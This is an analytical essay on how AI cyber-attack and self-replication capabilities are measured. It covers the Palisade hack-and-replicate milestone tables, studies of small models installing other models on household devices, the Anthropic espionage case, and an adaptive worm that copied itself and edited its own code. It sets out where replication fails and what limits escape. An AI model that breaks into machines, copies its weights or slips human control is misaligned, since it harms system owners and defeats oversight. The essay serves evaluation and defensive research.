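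A model can therefore solve nearly all the hard challenges in one set and still complete no attack in another. Difficulty linking the stages may explain this, but the new challenges were also harder and more realistic, so some of the individual steps may have been beyond the model too. Milestones would help to separate these explanations by distinguishing a model that regularly reached the second exploit and failed there from one that never got into the network. Google DeepMind gave only the end-to-end result, which it called preliminary.

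ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of a Google document from February 2026, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as stronger than Gemini 3 Pro on cyber tasks but still below Google's critical level. Other models have since completed long attacks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation from April 2026 in which a model from another developer finished a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero is therefore useful for comparing two kinds of test on the same model, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

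### OCCULT, MITRE's own framework

MITRE has also built a way to test AI models against the behaviour in its catalogue. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that cybersecurity experts can use to design repeatable tests of how a model might help with real attacks. The researchers wanted an alternative to all-or-nothing tests, such as capture-the-flag training exercises, where a player either finds the hidden text or doesn't. They were interested in uses of AI ranging from output that a human attacker acts on to fully automated attacks, according to SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*. Only the fully automated attacks resemble autonomous replication.

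The paper presents three trial benchmarks. One tests knowledge of attackers' methods with multiple-choice questions, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of them correctly. The main version has 30 questions covering 44 ATT&CK techniques, according to Cyber Security News, and in a longer version models averaged below 50% on two of the techniques. Sorting by technique helps here because it shows gaps that a high overall score would hide. Still, a model that can choose the right description of a technique from a list may be unable to carry out the technique.

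MITRE also tested models as agents in CyberLayer, a simulated network. Newer Llama and Mixtral models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, did markedly better there than earlier ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, based on an August 2025 interview with two of the researchers, reports that the team hoped to learn from such tests how well an agent did a task, how it adapted and how visible it was to defenders. The simulation records the agent's commands, its stated reasoning and what happens on the network. These records would distinguish an agent that recovers from a failed step from one that repeats it until time runs out, even if both used the same ATT&CK technique.

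### Mapping real misuse onto ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues applied ATT&CK to real misuse of a model. They studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because there was enough detail to identify their techniques. The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the attacker behaviour from the summary and matched it to ATT&CK techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

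Most accounts used the model to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, and 84% used it for some form of defense evasion, the most common tactic. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement within a compromised network. Anthropic could see only what people asked its models to do, so attackers may have done much of the later work by hand or with other tools.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat posed by the person behind the account, the model's contribution to the harm they wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add these components, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them, so a zero in any component makes the total zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, and it is how the kill chain works, but Anthropic wanted to decide which accounts most needed attention. Someone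 who has built working malware but has no known victim would score zero under multiplication, and Anthropic would still want to investigate that person. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that, because the components are added, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this, but the team also saw more accounts asking for help inside networks they had already entered. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. High-risk and low-risk accounts used the model for defense evasion about equally often, so how common a tactic is can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

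### What a list of techniques leaves out

The account with the maximum score belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Code ran much of the operation. The agent carried out reconnaissance, exploited flaws, moved through networks and extracted data, and it decided what to do next and what to take.

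ATT&CK had no place to record how much of an attack a model carries out on its own. One attacker might ask a model for a script, run it, read the result and come back the next day for another. A second might give an agent a target and let it work through the night. Both could use the same 20 techniques, but the second could go after many more targets at once. Evaluators would also miss this difference if they judged a model by how many techniques it can perform.

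The arrangement was the opposite in a working attack that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. The malware sent plain-language instructions to a language model and ran the code it got back. One of the MITRE researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that the malware had no "intelligent control" because the human operators had scripted the sequence and the model handled only the low-level steps.

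Coordination also depends on the software around the model. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers gave six language models an extra layer of software for conducting multi-stage attacks. With it, models could autonomously carry out such attacks in nine of ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. This suggests that even an accurate test of each separate skill can miss what a model could do with better software.

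These cases are a strong argument against counting techniques, but a weaker one against ATT&CK itself. Accounts that used lateral movement tended to have higher scores, so knowing which techniques an account used was still informative. The argument that coordination is what makes attackers dangerous also relies heavily on a single campaign. MITRE can also extend the catalogue. Guru and colleagues proposed new categories for autonomous behaviour that would apply across the existing techniques, and were discussing this with MITRE before version 20 added its AI-related entries.

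The case for a shared vocabulary is mostly practical. A security team that already organises its defences by ATT&CK technique can look up which techniques a model performs well and check whether it has defences against them. It can also rehearse an attack in which those steps are faster or cheaper than before. Google DeepMind researchers Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) accept in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that the frameworks need adapting for this, noting that the frameworks' designers did not have attackers with AI in mind.

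The vocabulary is worth keeping for defenders even though it leaves out coordination, because they can block a technique regardless of who or what is directing the attack. Coordination is harder to ignore when testing for autonomous replication, since working without human control is part of the definition. An agent could use the same techniques in separate RepliBench tasks and in the single hack-and-replicate run that Air and colleagues designed, but only the single run would require it to connect them itself.

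## Where replication attempts fail

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported how many runs reached each milestone in their hack-and-replicate experiment. For most of the ten models they tested, the runs got past the break-in but failed while the agent was trying to get a copy working on the machine it had taken over.

### The Palisade experiment

Each run used two containers on a private network, one for the agent and one for its target. The agent had to find a flaw in the target's web application, take full control of the machine, and install a working copy of a model and harness there. It received one set of instructions, which named the target, and then worked without human help.

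Air and colleagues made the targets deliberately easy. They built four web applications, each with a single flaw, and put no defences around them. Each application also held login details for its own server. Real applications rarely do, so a real intruder would usually need extra steps to get them. All ten models were tested on the same first target. Only Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest of four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, was tested on the others often enough to give a success rate.

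A run has eight milestones, split into two phases. In the break-in phase, the agent finds the application, retrieves the login details, logs in and confirms that it has full control. In the replication phase, it locates the model files, gets the weights onto the target, starts the software that runs the model, and gets an answer from the replica. A run succeeds if the replica answers, whether or not it could go on to copy itself.

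This definition of success is generous to the three Claude Opus and three GPT models because their replicas were copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working replica in 81% of runs, but the replica was a weaker agent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the same target.

The table gives cumulative rates against the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused. It omits two milestones at which few runs failed, finding the application and logging in.

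| Model | Runs counted | Login details | Full control | Found files | Weights on target | Started model | Replica answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 98% | 96% | 89% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 91% | 92% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
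| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 100% | 94% | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 72% | 64% | 26% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 58% | 56% | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 87% | 81% | 23% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are approximate because each model had only 25 to 85 runs. The Wilson method, which Air and colleagues use for their 95% confidence intervals, gives 2% to 18% for Opus 4's final rate, 8% to 31% for Opus 4.5, 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 10% to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could be due to chance, but the jump to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be. GPT-5's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%.

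### What a low final rate hides

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working replica in two of its 36 runs (6%). It took full control of the target in all 36 and found the weights in 35, but got them onto the target in only eight. The 6% success rate alone could suggest that the model was bad at hacking, when most of its failures came from transferring the weights.

Opus 4.5, released six months later, copied the weights in 32 of its 37 runs and started the software in 26, but only six of those replicas responded. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and started 34 replicas, of which 29 responded. With Opus 4.5, the main obstacle shifted from copying the weights to getting the copy to respond, and with Opus 4.6 it largely disappeared. Better hacking did not contribute to the rise from 6% to 81%, because Opus 4 could already do all the hacking the test required.

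OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both scored zero, although they too broke in more than 90% of the time. GPT-5 transferred the weights to the target in 20 of 47 runs but failed to start the model in all 20. It was about twice as likely as Opus 4 to transfer the weights, but Opus 4 has the higher final rate because two of its runs succeeded.

Near misses like these gave some warning before GPT-5.4 reached 33% in March 2026, but they did not increase steadily. GPT-5.1 transferred the weights in 26% of runs, down from 43% for GPT-5, so anyone watching that milestone in late 2025 might have thought the danger was receding.

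Milestones also show where a run failed but not why. "Started model" means only that the agent launched the necessary software. When a replica from Opus 4.5 then gave no answer, the software might have crashed while loading the weights, or the agent might have stopped before loading finished. Someone has to read the run records to find out which.

### Similar scores, different failures

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both produced a working replica in 33% of runs. Most of GPT-5.4's failures came at the step of starting the model. It broke in and gained full control in 34 of 36 runs and transferred the weights in 29, but started the model in only 12. All 12 replicas responded.

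Qwen3.6-27B failed mainly at retrieving the login details and starting the copied model. It failed to retrieve the login details in 20 of its 48 runs. In the other 28, it gained control of the machine. It transferred the weights in 27 of those runs but started the model in only 16. All 16 replicas responded.

In runs where the model gained full control, Qwen3.6-27B produced a replica 57% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 35% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B would therefore have scored well above GPT-5.4 in a test that granted access to the machine, as Pan and colleagues' test did, but well below it in a test that ended with the break-in.

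The two agents had slightly different tasks, however, which may explain some of GPT-5.4's trouble starting the model. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself, and it fits on one data-centre processor. GPT-5.4 had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has about 119 gigabytes of files and ran on two processors. The Qwen3.6-27B agent also worked on a machine where its own model was already running, so it had a working installation to imitate.

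Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are a fairer comparison because both installed the same model, and their final success rates are close, at 16% and 19%. Opus 4.5 got the weights onto the target in 32 of 37 runs but completed replication in only six of them. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got the weights there in only 9 of 47 runs but completed replication in all nine. Opus 4.5 had trouble mainly with the last step, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had trouble with nearly every earlier step, so an improvement that helped one might not help the other.

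### Failures that the test may have caused

The open-weight models worked in pairs of agents, in which one agent broke in and then launched another to do the copying. Air and colleagues split the work because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a long break-in would leave little room for the installation. The Claude and GPT models had large enough context windows for one agent to do both.

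The handover to a copying agent added a step that replication doesn't inherently require. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control in 30 runs, but the copying agent started in only 15 of them and located the model files in 12. Air and colleagues report that this model's largest drop was between gaining control and finding the files. Their detailed counts show that most of that drop happened at the handover, before the copying agent started. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a similar problem, with the copying agent starting in 10 of 25 runs. Qwen3.6-27B managed the handover in 27 of 28.

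An evaluator could attribute the 15 lost runs to a weakness in the model, since the instructions asked for the handover and a more capable model would have carried it out, but the harness also contributed. If it launched the copying agent automatically, the final rate might rise a good deal with the same model. Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses or instructions for specific open-weight models, so their rates are probably below what these models could achieve.

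Other runs failed after the handover. Air and colleagues say the usual causes were an overfull context window or a file transfer that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That seems right for the transfers, because a longer time limit or a faster connection would have fixed them. It is less clear for the context window. Filling the window with irrelevant output is a kind of inability, and an agent that does this would have the same problem outside the laboratory unless it had a better harness. Air and colleagues don't report how many runs failed for each reason, so nobody can recalculate the rates without the transfer failures.

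This explanation applies only to the open-weight models. Opus 4 and GPT-5 had no handover, so something else must explain their low success rates at copying the weights and starting the model.

### Which runs to count

Models refused in 517 of the 1,153 runs in the paper's tables, or 45%. Opus 4 never refused, Opus 4.6 refused in 10% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 refused in 56%. Counting refusals as failures therefore changes the final rates substantially, and more for some models than for others.

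| Model, first target | Working replicas | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% when refusals are excluded, but Qwen3.6-27B's rate is almost double GPT-5.4's when every run counts. The rate excluding refusals is the better guide to capability, but the rate across all runs is better for estimating what would happen if someone gave these instructions to the model as released.

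Excluding refusals gives a fair estimate of ability only if the remaining runs are typical, and they may not be. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the instructions, some of which told the copying agent more about what to copy. If the more helpful versions also drew fewer refusals, the remaining runs would overstate the model's ability, and a rate pooled across versions can't rule this out.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused inconsistently, even though the basic task was the same each time. It refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none of 114 runs against the second and in 78% of 421 runs against later ones. Air and colleagues attribute the high rate against later targets to an incidental feature of the instructions. A refusal rate this unstable is a poor basis for predicting how often a model would refuse a slightly different request.

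### Milestones that agents skipped

Only the second target's flaw offered a way around the login. Of 114 runs against it, 108 retrieved the login details, 90 logged in and 107 gained full control, so the "transition rate" from login to full control was 119%. At least 17 runs therefore gained full control without reaching the login milestone.

The figure before the impossible one is just as misleading, but harder to notice. Only 83% of the runs that had login details went on to log in, but most of the others had found a quicker way in, so the figure exaggerates the weakness at this stage. Treating logging in and gaining control as a single stage avoids the problem, since 107 of 114 runs passed it by one route or the other.

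GPT-5.1 shows a milder version of this pattern. It found the model files in 78 runs and gained full control in 77. The files were on the agent's own machine, so it could look for them before breaking in. The milestones are in the order Air and colleagues expected, but the agent did not have to follow it.

These two cases were noticed only because the rates passed 100%. If a few runs skip a milestone while others fail at it, the rate stays below 100% and nobody has a reason to question it. The totals don't show these skips, but an evaluator can find them by following each run separately and counting how many reached a milestone without reaching the one before it.

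### Copies that make copies

A replica that can repeat the whole process is more worrying than one that only answers questions. To test whether a replica could repeat the process, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful run, started Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from that state and gave it a new target with a different flaw. They then repeated this for a third round.

The replicas were good at breaking in. They gained full control in 94% of runs in the second round and 96% in the third, compared with 64% in the first. But they produced a working copy in only 10 of 114 runs (9%) in the second round and 6 of 94 (6%) in the third. In the first round, every run that transferred the weights also produced a working copy, compared with 10 of 22 in the second and 6 of 16 in the third.

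The experiment can't establish that copies get worse at copying, because each round used different targets and the numbers are small. The later rounds also started from machines that an agent had set up, and an untidy installation may be harder to reproduce than the evaluators' own. The weights were the same throughout, so any decline would have to come from something other than the weights.

Each round began from a saved success, so the 9% and 6% rates are for single links in a chain, not a whole chain. Air and colleagues also ran a version in which the copying agent launched the next attack itself. Working replicas appeared in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

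In the most realistic demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each through a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction. The evaluators stopped it while the last replica was still working. This proves that a fairly small open-weight model can produce a chain of three copies, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often such chains would succeed.

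### The search for machines

Even in that demonstration, the evaluators had rented the machines, made sure each could run the model, and given each one the address of the next. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find its own targets. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck for replication in the wild, but they did not test it.

A suitable target must be reachable over the internet, have a flaw the agent can exploit, and have enough graphics memory to run the model and enough disk space to store it. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have the right processors, and they expect an agent would need a better harness than theirs to search for such servers at scale.

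This is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement, but it limits what the milestone counts can show. A bottleneck in the table is only the worst of the stages tested. If an agent like Opus 4.6 could find a suitable machine in only one search out of a thousand (an invented number), its 81% would be a poor guide to its chance of replicating unaided. An evaluator tracking the risk would then do better to measure searching than to rerun the same eight milestones.

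Searching for targets matters less if a person is directing the agent, because that person could supply them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts commenting on the experiment were more concerned about criminals using AI agents this way than about an AI acting out of control on its own. An agent that depends on someone else for its targets isn't fully autonomous, so a low score for searching would be reassuring about the risk of escape, but criminals could still use the agent.

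Smaller models would ease the shortage of machines. Qwen3.6-27B already needs half as many processors as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and did better in the test. If a capable model could run on household devices, an agent would have millions of possible targets, many of them badly secured.

### Small models on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, contains several experiments, each on a different part of replication. Headlines tended to merge them.

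The experiment with 15 television boxes was about hardware, and no agent copied itself. The researchers split the model and installed it themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. According to 华尔街见闻, automated programs usually fail at this step because every combination of hardware and operating system produces its own errors. Qwen3.5-9B had to install Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, on machines ranging from a small circuit board to a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware.

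Only the third experiment joined the steps together. The researchers set up eight firewalled cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started the agent on one of them. It had to find the others, copy files to them, get a model running on each and continue from there. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 96%.

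The smaller models' trouble with joining the steps seems to conflict with the Palisade result, in which a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed the whole process in a third of its runs. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Qwen3.6-27B moved between similar data-centre machines, had a separate agent for the copying and needed to make only one copy to succeed. In the Anthropic test, the agent had to work with devices not normally used to run language models, and it had to reach all eight. So the claim that small models can't yet join the steps is true of the Anthropic test, but not of replication in general.

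In a further experiment, the small models improved without any change to their weights. Each new agent inherited notes that earlier agents had written about their attempts to set up a model, and the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. 华尔街见闻 adds that letting Qwen3.5-9B ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice did not help, because the small model could not come up with useful questions when it was stuck.

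Stage results that treat attempts as separate don't account for what replicas could learn from each other. A 45% success rate for setting up a model, for example, applies to an agent that starts without notes from earlier attempts. Replicas that shared notes would do better over time, but an evaluator who reset the environment before each run would not see the improvement.

### How much the small-device study proves

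The eight imitation devices required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound on real-world success. They gave the agent access and tested the stages that follow, much as Pan and colleagues had done.

A more serious limitation is that the agent did not copy the model that controlled it. GLM-5.2 directed the process and installed a different model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the imitation devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the directing model ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but disconnecting that server would have stopped the system they tested.

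The researchers acknowledged, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Their experiments show separately that cheap devices can run a mid-sized model, that a small model can set up another one on strange hardware, and that a larger model can manage a chain of installations. Nobody has yet shown one small model doing all of this from the devices it has taken over.

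Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still fell short of its headline. His reasons, as Nolan lists them, are that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and access to the machines was open. The instructions are not a real flaw, since a test of capability has to tell the agent what to do. The open access is a fair objection to calling this a complete replication, though it doesn't undermine the finding about the later stages. Kurtzer's strongest objection is to the headline, because "self-replicating" suggests that a model copied itself, and in the eight-machine test the model copied something other than itself.

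Zhou and Freeman also measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, with small replicators possible soon after. They called this a rough estimate, and it depends on the past rate of improvement continuing.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the Palisade experiment. Both replication studies therefore found reliable success on an easy chain at about the same level of ability, although one used data-centre machines and the other imitation household devices. This agreement makes the choice of GLM-5.2 as a benchmark more convincing than five trials alone would.

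By 19 October, The Dispute Index had collected comments on the study but no attempts to repeat it. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on general tests would still have to complete the eight-machine chain, and to do so while running on the devices themselves. A step that takes an agent in a data centre a few minutes could take hours on the television boxes, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days.

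## Whether stage results predict success on the whole chain

Good results on separate stages don't guarantee success on the whole chain, as the small models in the Anthropic study showed. How closely stage results predict that success depends on whether evaluators measured the stages in the same runs, in separate tests, or from saved points partway through.

### The product formula

As in the invented four-stage test, the end-to-end rate is the product of the transition rates if no run skips a stage. For a chain of *n* stages,

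P(whole chain) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(*n* | all earlier stages)

where the vertical bar means "given that the agent has completed". Because each chance is conditional on the stages before, the stages don't have to be independent of each other.

Claude Opus 4.5's runs in the Palisade experiment show how this works. All 37 counted runs got as far as finding the model files. The counts that Air and colleagues report for the last three milestones then give

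32/37 × 26/32 × 6/26 = 6/37 ≈ 16%

The 32s and 26s cancel, which leaves six successes divided by 37 runs. Such counts always cancel when the rates come from one set of full runs, so multiplying the rates doesn't make the estimate more precise.

Stage counts from the same runs help diagnose failures and estimate the effect of a change. If Opus 4.5's replicas had responded as often as Opus 4.6's did, its end-to-end rate would have been about 60% (32/37 × 26/32 × 29/34). This estimate assumes that the last step can improve alone, but Opus 4.6's replicas may have responded more often because it had set them up more carefully in earlier stages.

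Using conditional success rates matters much more when evaluators test each stage separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages on easy machines and a 10% chance on hard ones, and that half of all machines are easy and half are hard. Tested separately on a random mix of machines, the agent would score 50% at every stage, and multiplying those scores would give an estimate of about 6% for the whole chain. Its real success rate would be about 33%, because it would complete the chain on 66% of the easy machines and almost none of the hard ones. Runs that pass the early stages are mostly on easy machines, so their chances at the later stages are much better than 50%.

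Separate tests can also overestimate success on the whole chain, because models are often worse at combining tasks than at doing them one at a time. Irregular concludes from this that single-task tests underestimate operational risk, but multiplying the single-task scores would overestimate what the models can do unaided.

### Estimating rare successes

Despite these problems, evaluators have a good reason to test stages separately. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 1,000 full runs to see one success, and each run may take hours. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two methods that need fewer full runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains both methods and tests their accuracy.

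In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task at natural checkpoints and start each trial as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues created these starting points from a human-written solution. Højmark and colleagues instead used a randomly chosen saved run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone. In both versions, evaluators estimate the success rate for the whole task by multiplying the success rates at each milestone.

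If a task has two equally long stages, each with a 10% chance of success, the whole task has a 1% chance. In 100 full runs, only about ten would reach the second stage, and there is a 37% chance that none would finish. With about the same amount of work, evaluators could instead make 100 attempts at each stage and learn as much about the second as about the first. The standard deviation of the estimated success rate for the whole task, a measure of how much the estimate varies by luck, would fall from 1.0 percentage points to about 0.43.

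Højmark and colleagues show that this advantage is general. With *N* trials, a true success rate of *p* and stage rates of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each estimate is

full runs: *p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

milestones: *p*² × [(1/*p*₁ − 1) + … + (1/*p*ₙ − 1)] / *N*

and the milestone figure is never larger. Their expression for the milestone variance leaves out some small terms, but the conclusion still holds with them included. The proof does assume that the task really is a fixed sequence of stages and that the checkpoints are typical of what the agent would face.

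When an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model produces several possible next actions, and a human expert goes through them from most to least probable, stopping at the first that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number *i* on the list, the step counts as having a probability of

1 / (*i* × (*i* + 1))

which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The estimate for the task is the product over all the steps. An agent that needs little help should therefore get a higher estimate than one that needs a lot.

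### Why the estimates come out too low

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic or maths problems, none of which concerned replication. Using GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, they made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They graded the full runs both strictly, which required the agent to submit the right answer to every milestone in the right order, and leniently, which required only the right final answer.

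| Task | Full runs, strict | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Solving puzzles in a series of folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Modifying a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method worked well. The measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task, the program modification. Success on that task was so rare that very few runs may have passed the first milestone. If so, every later trial started from one of those few saved runs and inherited its flaws.

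Under lenient grading, the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the measured rate lay outside the interval. The method underestimates success because it counts only the route that the evaluators planned. In 33 of the 100 runs of the folder puzzle, for example, the agent reached the right final answer without passing every milestone in order, and the method treats those runs as failures. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, in which each part depended on the one before, and they expect the bias to be worse on complex tasks with more possible solutions.

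This affects some stages of replication more than others. A model can't start on a machine before its weights are there, so a checkpoint between copying and starting should do little harm. A checkpoint can do more harm while the agent is breaking into the machine. On the Palisade target whose flaw let agents bypass the login, a test that required them to log in first would have missed some of the successful break-ins.

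Best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates had little relation to the actual success rates and were too low for every task when graded on the final answer. Its main flaw is that it never gives a step more than a 50% chance of success, even if every action on the list would have worked. The doubling task has eight milestones, so the method estimated a success rate of 0.4% (eight steps at 50% each), but the agent completed the task 96% of the time. Adding a trivial step to any task, such as printing a greeting at the end, halves the estimate. The estimates were too low even though Højmark and colleagues left out assisted runs that failed, which should have raised the estimates.

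An estimate that errs on the low side might be acceptable for an ordinary benchmark, but underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, because a developer could use the low estimate to argue that a model is safe. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat a milestone estimate as an upper limit on the agent's ability unless they can show that the agent has no other route to replication.

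The repeated rounds in the Palisade experiment resemble a milestone test, since each later round began from a saved success. Multiplying the rates for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gives an estimate for a chain of three copies:

9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.1%

Direct measurement would take around 900 full attempts per success. This estimate is rough because the three rates are based on only nine, ten and six successes, so chance alone could make it wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. It also excludes refusals and assumes only one attempt at each copy, so an agent that tried again after a failure would do better.

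### Changing one part of the agent

Stage counts can point to the wrong weakness. An agent that can't start its replica may have made the decisive mistake earlier, for example by choosing an unsuitable way to install the software. In *PSE*, Cao and Liu (2026) instead look for an agent's weaknesses by replacing one part of the agent with a weaker model and measuring the effect on final success.

The researchers divided the agent's work into planning (deciding whether to look for a tool, use one or stop), selection (choosing the tool) and execution (filling in the details of the command). The agent may do all three many times in one task, so they are not stages. In the reference version, Claude Opus 5.5 did all three jobs. The researchers then gave one job at a time to the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5. The tests, published in November 2026, used 600 simulated business tasks in areas such as sales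 and finance.

In the paper's table, success fell from 33% to 19% when Haiku did the planning, to 23% when it did the execution and to 26% when it did the selection. The figures in the text differ, with a fall from 29% to 15% for planning, but the ranking is the same. Substituting Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized model, lowered success by only one to five percentage points, and planning was again the most sensitive part.

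Losses that small could be due to chance, because each version attempted each task only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of software tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. The 14-point loss from Haiku's planning is well above that range.

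Cao and Liu's results also allow a rough check of whether losses multiply. If they did, an agent that used Haiku for all three jobs would succeed about 10% of the time (0.33 × 19/33 × 26/33 × 23/33). The paper's table gives 14% for Haiku working alone, but its text gives 5%, so the check is inconclusive.

Weak planning may partly be a lack of knowledge. When Haiku received a fixed set of tools and a description of how work in each area is usually done, its success rate rose to 38%, higher than Opus 5.5's without that help. Inherited notes had a similar effect on the small models in the Anthropic study. Business software tasks are very different from replication, so planning may not also be the main limit for replication. But the result is a reason not to assume that the stage where most runs stop is the one developers would have to improve.

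### A worm that keeps trying

The studies discussed so far mostly treat a failed attempt as the end of a run, but an agent spreading through a network could try again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent can retry, using a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, whereas the worm in this study used a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine.

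The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor, and it operated within an elaborate harness. The researchers released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, such as a printer and a camera. Each virtual machine had at least one deliberate weakness. They did 15 runs of seven days each, without human help.

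On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and launched a copy of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies for an average of about five generations. Three machines had flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up the published advisories, and it gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on those machines.

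The evidence for the later milestones is fairly strong, because Guan and colleagues connected to each machine independently to check that the worm had control and that a copy was running or had run. They didn't rely on the worm's logs alone, since it could edit its own code and sometimes did. The evidence that the worm identified a weakness is less certain, because another language model judged whether the worm's description matched the real flaw.

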